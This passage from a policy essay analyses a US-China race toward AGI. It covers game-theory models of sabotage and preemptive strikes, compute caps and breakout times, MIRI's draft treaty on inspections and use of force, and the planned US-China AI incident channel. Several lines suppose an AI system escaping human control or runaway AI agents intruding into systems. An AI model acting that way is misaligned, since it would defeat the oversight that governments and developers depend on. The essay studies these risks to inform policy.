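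Root then adds three complications. AGI might produce "wonder weapons" that upset the military balance, the two countries might face the same choice repeatedly, and each might be able to strike preemptively. Each makes the competition stronger and less stable.

The numbers below are invented to show how the option of striking first can have this effect. They give the value of each outcome to the United States, and China's values mirror them.

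| American choice | China cooperates | China sabotages | China strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 10 | 1 | −12 |
| Sabotage | 12 | 4 | −10 |
| Strike | 8 | 6 | −8 |

Without the option to strike, both countries sabotage and get 4 each. Each would get 10 if both cooperated, but either could then get 12 by sabotaging. When strikes are possible, mutual sabotage is no longer stable, because a country can get 6 instead of 4 by striking. If both strike, each gets −8. Neither can then do better by changing only its own choice, though both would prefer any outcome in which nobody strikes.

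Repetition makes things worse, which is more surprising because players who meet repeatedly can usually encourage cooperation by threatening to punish cheating later. With the values above and no strikes, a country that sabotages once gains 2 immediately but loses 6 in every later round if its rival retaliates forever. Cooperation is then worthwhile if the chance of another round is above 25 percent. But the threat of retaliation is weak when the next breakthrough could end the game. If a wonder weapon raised the immediate value of sabotage from 12 to 40, the chance of another round would have to be above 83 percent.

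Root's results change again when the model includes risks that accumulate for both countries, such as misuse, loss of control or the spread of dangerous AI to others. These risks could make it worthwhile to cooperate on limiting that spread. In the table above, suppose the shared risks reduce each country's payoff by 5 unless both cooperate. Sabotaging a cooperative rival is then worth 7, less than the 10 from cooperating. But if the rival sabotages or strikes, cooperating is still the worst reply. Cooperation becomes possible, but each country still needs to be confident that the other will cooperate.

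Mutual sabotage can look better if the aim is to slow AI down. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that deterrence through sabotage would slow both sides, whereas racers try to slow only their rivals. In Root's growth payoffs, this slowdown counts mainly as a loss. Someone who feared uncontrolled AI more than lost growth would view it more favorably, provided the sabotage did not escalate to strikes.

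In their earlier RAND study, Abraham and colleagues model a race between two countries without sabotage or strikes. Each country chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first to build AGI gets A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both suffer a shared loss c. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a chance x, below one half, of finishing first.

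*racing alone pays if (0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c*

Suppose A is 100, B is 40 and x is 20 percent, so the left side is 18. If the shared cost is 10, each country accelerates whatever the other does, which is a prisoner's dilemma. If the cost is 25, each country prefers the baseline only if it is at least 72 percent confident that its rival will keep to it too, since the threshold is 18 divided by the cost. If the cost is 50, it needs to be only 36 percent confident.

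Abraham and colleagues also let the race continue over many rounds, each of which may or may not produce AGI. Their finding on repetition is more hopeful than Root's: countries can cooperate for a long time if AGI is unlikely in any one round and the steady benefits of the baseline pace are good enough. In the example with a cost of 10, suppose both countries choose a fixed pace at the start. For cooperation to hold, the baseline has to yield roughly 0.9 more per round than accelerating alone if the chance of AGI in each round is 10 percent, and 8 more if the chance is 50 percent. Cooperation is therefore easier to sustain while AGI is distant, and a cap with a long breakout time would keep it distant.

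The sabotage and restraint in these models depend on the models' assumptions and are not forecasts. Root's first result follows from payoffs that make sabotage the better choice from the start. In the study by Abraham and colleagues, exactly one country always builds AGI, so even the cautious choice is a slower race rather than a cap. Both countries also share the same information and view of the risks. In a real crisis, countries might see the risks differently, and Abraham and colleagues stress that cooperation would require reliable ways for countries to verify each other's choices.

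### When is each side right?

How long a dangerous period lasts matters as much as how dangerous it is. Suppose a serious crisis begins once every five years on average. In the open race from the start of this section, the warning margin is negative for the last nine months. A cap with a four-month breakout time keeps it negative for as long as the cap lasts, here ten years. With invented chances of an attack in each crisis, the totals look like this:

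| | Period at risk | Crises that lead to an attack | Total chance of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open race | 9 months | 1 in 20 | 0.7% |
| Cap with a four-month breakout time | 10 years | 1 in 20 | 9.5% |
| Cap with a two-year breakout time | 10 years | 1 in 200 | 1% |

The race ends when somebody has the dangerous system, and the table leaves out what happens after that. On these figures the race looks safest because it ends soonest. Over the ten years, the short-breakout cap is safer than the race if the end of the race carries more than about a 9 percent chance of disaster. For the long-breakout cap, that threshold is about a quarter of 1 percent.

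If a race follows anyway when the cap expires, the cap has only postponed the disaster and added ten years of crises. It has to allow some progress while it lasts, such as safer AI or better relations. Critics of caps have a strong case if nobody expects such progress, if a rival could hide a project running at a large fraction of full speed, or if powerful AI would spread too slowly to give anyone a decisive lead. A short-breakout cap would then bring most of the danger of a crisis and few benefits.

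The case for a cap is strong if the final stage of a race would be fast, hard to see and possibly decisive, and if inspectors could catch a large hidden project well before it finished. It is strongest while both countries are still far from a dangerous system. If a government waits until the last months of a race to propose a cap, the cap would hold both countries at the most unstable point of their rivalry, unless they also agree to move back from it.

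Frelinger and Mueller would avoid choosing between winning the race and restricting it. They want the United States to make AI systems more resilient and, whichever course AI takes, to prepare to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons. This makes sense for a government that does not know how long a breakout would take. But if the first dangerous system would be decisive, resilience can't replace a long breakout time, because surviving an attack on its data centers would not help a country that had already lost.

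## What could reduce the pressure to act first?

Under a compute cap, a government has less reason to act first if its rival would need longer to break out, or if the government could detect and respond to a breakout faster. It also has less reason if the rival's lead would do it little harm, or if someone can determine whether a suspected breakout is real before leaders have to decide. There are proposals for achieving each of these, but nearly all of them make something else worse.

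### Lengthening the breakout time

The draft agreement that Scher and colleagues at MIRI published in November 2025 is one of the most detailed plans. It would put the United States and China in charge of a coalition open to other countries, and it would regulate training runs by size. Anyone could carry out a run of less than 10²² operations without permission. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ would require an advance report with the code and data, and written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Anything larger would be illegal. Further training of models that existed before the agreement would be capped at 10²³ operations.

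The draft would give countries 120 days to move every group of more than 16 H100s into declared, monitored sites. It exempts smaller owners because 16 chips would need about two years to reach the legal limit.

These rules slow secret cheating, but they do much less against a government that expels the inspectors and uses the chips they were watching. Scher and colleagues discuss this objection and write that a breakout might take a decade or more if countries dismantled the existing chips and the industry that makes them. Their plan lets countries keep the chips so that people can go on using today's AI, and it relies on verification and the will to enforce the agreement to compensate for the shorter breakout time. But verification can't slow an open breakout, so the plan depends almost entirely on enforcement to deal with one.

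Countries could also scrap some of their chips. In the first section's example, cutting the stock from a million chips to 100,000 lengthened the run from two weeks to 145 days. But users would lose nine tenths of the computing power behind their AI services, and a few thousand hidden chips would matter more.

Breakout times would shrink again if algorithms kept improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a training run that takes 12 months today would take four months on the same chips a year from now. The draft therefore bans research that makes AI more capable or more efficient to train. Inspectors would find this ban much harder to check than a count of chips, since a few researchers with ordinary computers might make progress on a new approach unnoticed.

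### Detecting a breakout sooner

The draft requires each country to update its register of chips every 90 days. Those updates alone would be too slow for a four-month breakout, because a state that diverted chips just after filing could have three months before its next update was due. The draft also provides for 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips, inspectors at the sites, interviews with researchers, and asylum for whistleblowers and their families. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical researchers, few enough for governments to keep track of many of them.

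An inspector inside a data center might notice within days that chips had stopped serving customers. But inspection also shows a rival what to bomb, as Schelling warned, and some governments will refuse to let a rival interview the people who know their most valuable secrets.

### Responding sooner

A government could match a rival's breakout faster by keeping a training team and a reserve of chips ready, but this also shortens its own breakout time.

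In the first section's example, a 12-month breakout left a warning margin of 3 months (12 − 3 − 6). If both sides keep a reserve that saves three months of preparation, the response takes 3 months, but a breakout now takes only 9:

*9 − 3 − 3 = 3 months*

The margin is unchanged, but there are three fewer months for diplomacy before one side has a dangerous system. If only one side keeps a reserve, the other's margin falls to 9 − 3 − 6, or zero. So a ready reserve helps only if it shortens the response by more than it shortens a breakout. Governments might achieve this by locking the reserved chips under joint control and releasing them only after inspectors confirm that the other side has broken out. But a government that feared being cheated would worry about who could unlock the chips.

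A less demanding option is for the two sides to agree on matching steps in advance. If one exceeded the limit by a certain amount, the other could train up to the same level, with inspectors still present. Both would return to the old limit once the first complied. This threat is easier to believe than the threat of a missile strike, but every step takes both countries closer to the system they agreed not to build. A false alarm could also start a real race.

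Cutting off chip deliveries doesn't shorten anyone's breakout time. It works slowly, however, against a country that already has the chips it needs.

### Making a lead worth less

RAND's "AGI Rideout" strategy, by Frelinger and Mueller, starts from the danger of an all-out race in which both sides expect the first country to reach AGI to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. It takes inspiration from the developments that stabilized the US-Soviet nuclear rivalry. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to prioritize avoiding disaster on the way to AGI and to keep as many options as possible open for later leaders. They would do this with the resilient AI systems and countermeasures described in the previous section.

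Making a lead less valuable and second place less painful weakens the motive for acting first, whatever the breakout time. In the racing game used earlier, these changes cut the confidence a government needed in its rival from 89 to 50 percent. A country can also begin making them without a treaty or its rival's consent, which isn't possible under any form of cap.

Scher and colleagues doubt that defenses would be enough. They expect advanced AI to produce some weapons that are cheap to use and very hard to defend against, possibly including biological weapons. Even where defense eventually wins, they expect a period in which AI can attack computer systems that nobody has yet secured. Resilience would also do little against their main fear, an AI system that escapes human control. But an imperfect defense can still help in a crisis by making a rival unsure that a short lead would be decisive,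 which gives that rival less reason to gamble on getting one.

### What MIRI's draft does in a dispute

Suppose American intelligence suspects a Chinese data center of hosting an illegal training run. Under the draft agreement, the United States sends its concern to China and copies the governing bodies. China must acknowledge the concern within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The equivalent deadline for an explanation in the Chemical Weapons Convention is ten days, and Scher and colleagues think even five may be too long for AI.

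If the explanation doesn't satisfy Washington, it can ask for a challenge inspection, a visit to a suspect site at short notice. The host has to let the inspectors in within 24 hours of the decision to inspect. Meanwhile, officials from another country may watch the site and search vehicles leaving it, to stop anyone driving the chips away. No country has to accept more than 20 such visits a year. In the earlier example, inspectors of 100 sites had about one false alarm a month. If a crisis quadrupled that rate and each alarm needed a visit, the quota would run out in five months.

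The larger problem is that either the United States or China can block an inspection of itself. They are the first two members of the Executive Council, which has to approve the inspection by consensus. The Council also needs consensus to find a violation or call for sanctions, and the draft gives it no deadline.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related draft from If Anyone Builds It, has a council of 15 countries that approves inspections by majority vote. Neither superpower could block an inspection alone, and both might refuse to sign for that reason. The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further by letting an inspection requested by a member proceed unless three quarters of the council vote within 12 hours to stop it. No member requested one in the convention's first 25 years, so a fast procedure may go unused if governments consider the implied accusation too provocative.

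### Does permission to attack deter a breakout?

Article XII of MIRI's draft agreement permits "Protective Actions" against a state when there is credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the agreement, or is about to. These actions include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. They must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. The state that acts must publicly name its targets and say what would make it stop, and it may not use the action to take territory or change a government. Other members promise not to retaliate.

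Scher and colleagues argue that states would use force against such a project whatever a treaty's terms, and that stating this explicitly strengthens deterrence and makes abuse harder. The argument is persuasive in the case of a small country considering a secret project, because it would know in advance that the great powers had agreed not to protect it.

Between the United States and China, the article could make it easier to attack on weak evidence. The United States would need China's consent to inspect it, but could strike China on its own judgment that the evidence is credible. The Council reviews the strike afterward, again by consensus, so the attacker can block a finding against itself. The draft also directs members to assume that any unauthorized development beyond its limits is aimed at superintelligence, even a run 2 percent over the ceiling. Members should try sanctions and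 the UN first, except in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations", which would cover almost any suspected breakout lasting four months.

Whether such an article deters depends on which states it puts at risk. In an earlier example, a state that kept to the cap faced a 2 percent monthly risk of attack, while a state that was breaking out faced a 6 percent monthly risk until it finished and was safe after that.

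| Effect of permitting force | Risk over two years of keeping the cap | Risk during a four-month breakout |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 22% |
| Doubles both monthly risks | 62% | 40% |
| Doubles only the risk to a state that breaks out | 38% | 40% |

The last row is the only one in which a frightened state is safer keeping the cap, and the margin is small. If permission to use force also makes attacks on innocent states more common, it gives those states a stronger reason to break out.

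Negotiators could narrow the article by allowing force only after a state had refused or failed an inspection. States would then have to seek an inspection before attacking. This would also give a cheating state extra days before it could be attacked, and a state that refused entry to protect a military secret would become a legal target.

### Complaints in private

The United States and the Soviet Union handled such suspicions more quietly. In 1972 they set up the Standing Consultative Commission to deal with questions about their new arms treaties. Its delegations met in Geneva at least twice a year, and either side could ask for a special session. The two sides kept the proceedings secret unless both agreed to publish something.

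A complaint usually began with satellite photographs. Officials in the complaining government decided whether the matter was serious enough to raise, and their commissioner then put it to the other side. The other delegation took the question home and came back with an explanation, sometimes with extra information. The two sides could then agree on a clearer rule, or one of them could change what it was doing. The commission had no judge and could not impose a penalty. If it could not settle a dispute, the matter went back to the two governments.

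In 1973 American intelligence saw the Soviet Union digging new silos at its missile fields, which would have broken the treaty if they were for missiles. Soviet officials said they were control posts for launching missiles from other silos. The Americans kept watching, gradually came to agree, and closed the matter in 1977. The Soviet Union also fell behind in dismantling old launchers and admitted it. It agreed to hold back new missile submarines from sea trials until it had caught up, which made up for the breach without anyone abandoning the treaty. The United States also made concessions, shrinking the large covers over its silos by nearly half after the Soviet Union complained that they blocked the view of satellites.

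The commission did much worse with a large radar that American intelligence found near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, in 1983. Soviet officials insisted for years that it was for tracking objects in space, and admitted only in 1989 that it violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. By then the Reagan administration had made its accusations public. Private talks can save a government from embarrassment when it wants to correct a problem, but a government that doesn't want to can use them to stall.

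Both sides could be this patient because each had thousands of nuclear weapons. A few extra silos would not have let the Soviet Union win a war, so Washington could spend four years finding out what they were for. A state that suspected an AI breakout could be as patient only if the breakout time were very long.

### Snapback and its clock

The negotiators of the 2015 Iran deal wanted a process that nobody could drag out. A country that thought another was breaking the deal could start this sequence:

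| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The country complains to a joint commission of the deal's members |
| 15 | Foreign ministers can take up the dispute, and a three-person board can give an opinion |
| 30 | The commission considers the board's opinion for up to five days |
| 35 | The country may stop carrying out its own commitments or notify the UN Security Council |
| 65 | UN sanctions return, unless the Council has voted to keep them lifted |

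Under the last step, known as snapback, sanctions on Iran would return unless the Council passed a resolution to stop them. Britain, France or the United States could veto that resolution, so Russia and China could not use their vetoes to block the sanctions the way they normally could have.

A separate process, which took at most 24 days, covered access to suspect sites. If Iran and the inspectors couldn't agree within 14 days, the commission had seven days to decide what Iran should do, and Iran then had three days to do it. Five of its eight votes were enough for a decision, so Iran, Russia and China together could not prevent a visit.

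Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback on August 28, 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later, on schedule. Iran, Russia and China refused to accept that the sanctions were legally in force. By then Israel and the United States had already bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and for years Iran's breakout time had been only days or weeks. The month-long process began only when a government complained, and governments put that off because restoring sanctions would probably destroy the deal. Iran had stated in the deal's text that it would treat returning sanctions as grounds to stop complying.

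The UN could not impose sanctions on the United States or China, since each has a veto, but an AI agreement could use the same reversed default. For example, a large data center's license could expire every month unless inspectors from both countries renewed it. A government could then no longer stall by refusing to answer. Either country could abuse this by withholding renewal over an unrelated dispute.

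### Four months or a year?

Time spent on a complaint reduces the time left to stop a breakout. If the first suspicion arises one month into a four-month breakout, 90 days remain, counting each month as 30 days. If it arises three months into a year-long breakout, 270 days remain.

| Procedure | Days it takes | Days left in a four-month breakout | Days left in a year-long breakout |
|---|---|---|---|
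| MIRI's explanation and inspection, if both sides agree at once | 6 | 84 | 264 |
| Iran deal's dispute over access | 24 | 66 | 246 |
| Iran deal's full process, ending in sanctions | 65 | 25 | 205 |
| Regular session of a body that meets twice a year | up to about 180 | none | 90 |

If a breakout takes a year, even the full Iran process leaves more than the six months that other states needed to respond in the earlier examples. If it takes four months, states could use the first two procedures to find out what is happening, but they would have less than six months to respond whichever procedure they used. Sanctions imposed 25 days before the end of the breakout would change very little.

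The Standing Consultative Commission's regular meetings are too infrequent to respond to a breakout of either length, but a special session could begin much sooner. Regular meetings would still be valuable in calm periods, when negotiators could settle what counts as a lawful chip replacement, or how to treat missing records, before a crisis made those questions urgent.

### Closing a site while inspectors look

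When breakout time is short, the most useful response is to halt progress toward breakout without destroying anything. The owner of a suspect site could switch off its chips while inspectors investigate and receive compensation if they find nothing. Scher and colleagues already let their agreement's technical staff pause a declared training run if the model shows worrying abilities, and inspectors at a declared site can confirm that chips are powered down.

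In an earlier example, a second check took two months and made the response to an eight-month breakout one month late. If the chips are off during those two months, the breakout takes ten months, so the government can check its evidence and still finish its response a month early.

Idling chips by mistake would also be cheap. If 100,000 chips stood idle for two weeks and each would otherwise have earned 2 dollars an hour (an assumed price), the owner would lose about 67 million dollars. An accuser who covered that loss after each false alarm, and whose alarms were right 27 percent of the time, would pay an average of 49 million dollars per alarm, far less than the cost of even a small war.

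But a shutdown has no effect on chips at hidden sites. It could also take away computing that the accused government needs in a military crisis, when suspicions are most likely. And a government planning its own breakout could accuse its rival just to have the rival's chips switched off. Requiring the accuser to switch off an equal number of its own chips would remove that advantage, although it might discourage honest complaints.

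If the owner refused, the next steps could be a halt to chip deliveries and then matched training, with each step ending once inspectors had access. This sequence is gentler than MAIM's escalation ladder because it leaves out sabotage. It would work best if the two governments had agreed on the steps and rehearsed them beforehand, so that neither mistook a planned step for the start of an attack. But because the steps would be predictable, a cheater could work out how far to go before anything serious happened.

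### The US–China incident channel

The United States and China have no procedure like this for AI, but in September 2026 they agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and to hold a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. A White House statement calls this a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, while a Chinese one calls it an "AI" dialogue (ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit produced no formal AI agreement.

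US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that either side should be able to promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its models. By mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel for these warnings or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). It was also unclear what counted as an incident. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche asks how either government could assure the other that an intrusion by runaway AI agents was not a deliberate attack.

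Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents, or they would have nothing to pass on. They would then need an agreed threshold for notifying each other and technical staff to run the channel. Triolo thought the channel could stay useful when tensions were high if both sides could protect sensitive information.

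Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent counted their understanding on human control of military AI among the main achievements of Trump's trip. That understanding might prevent an automated strike on a data center, but a frightened president could still order one on bad evidence. The same week, Washington tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

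The two governments scheduled the next round of the dialogue for November 27, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the first round in September. The leaders are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

The planned channel would carry warnings about accidents. There is no compute cap, so it would not handle complaints about one. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an AI arms control treaty was very unlikely for the foreseeable future. The channel could still give officials practice in explaining odd events to each other, practice that the Standing Consultative Commission's delegates had years to gain.

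The military channels between the United States and China show how such a link can fail. Their defense officials discussed crisis communication in Washington on November 2 and 3, and their navies held safety talks in Shanghai later that month. But Beijing suspended a hotline with the United States after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022. The two sides agreed to restore it in November 2023 but then used it little, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. The naval safety meetings also stopped in August 2022 and resumed only in April 2024, as UA.News' *US and China agree 2027 maritime working group agenda* reports. A state with a four-month breakout time could have broken out during that 20-month gap.
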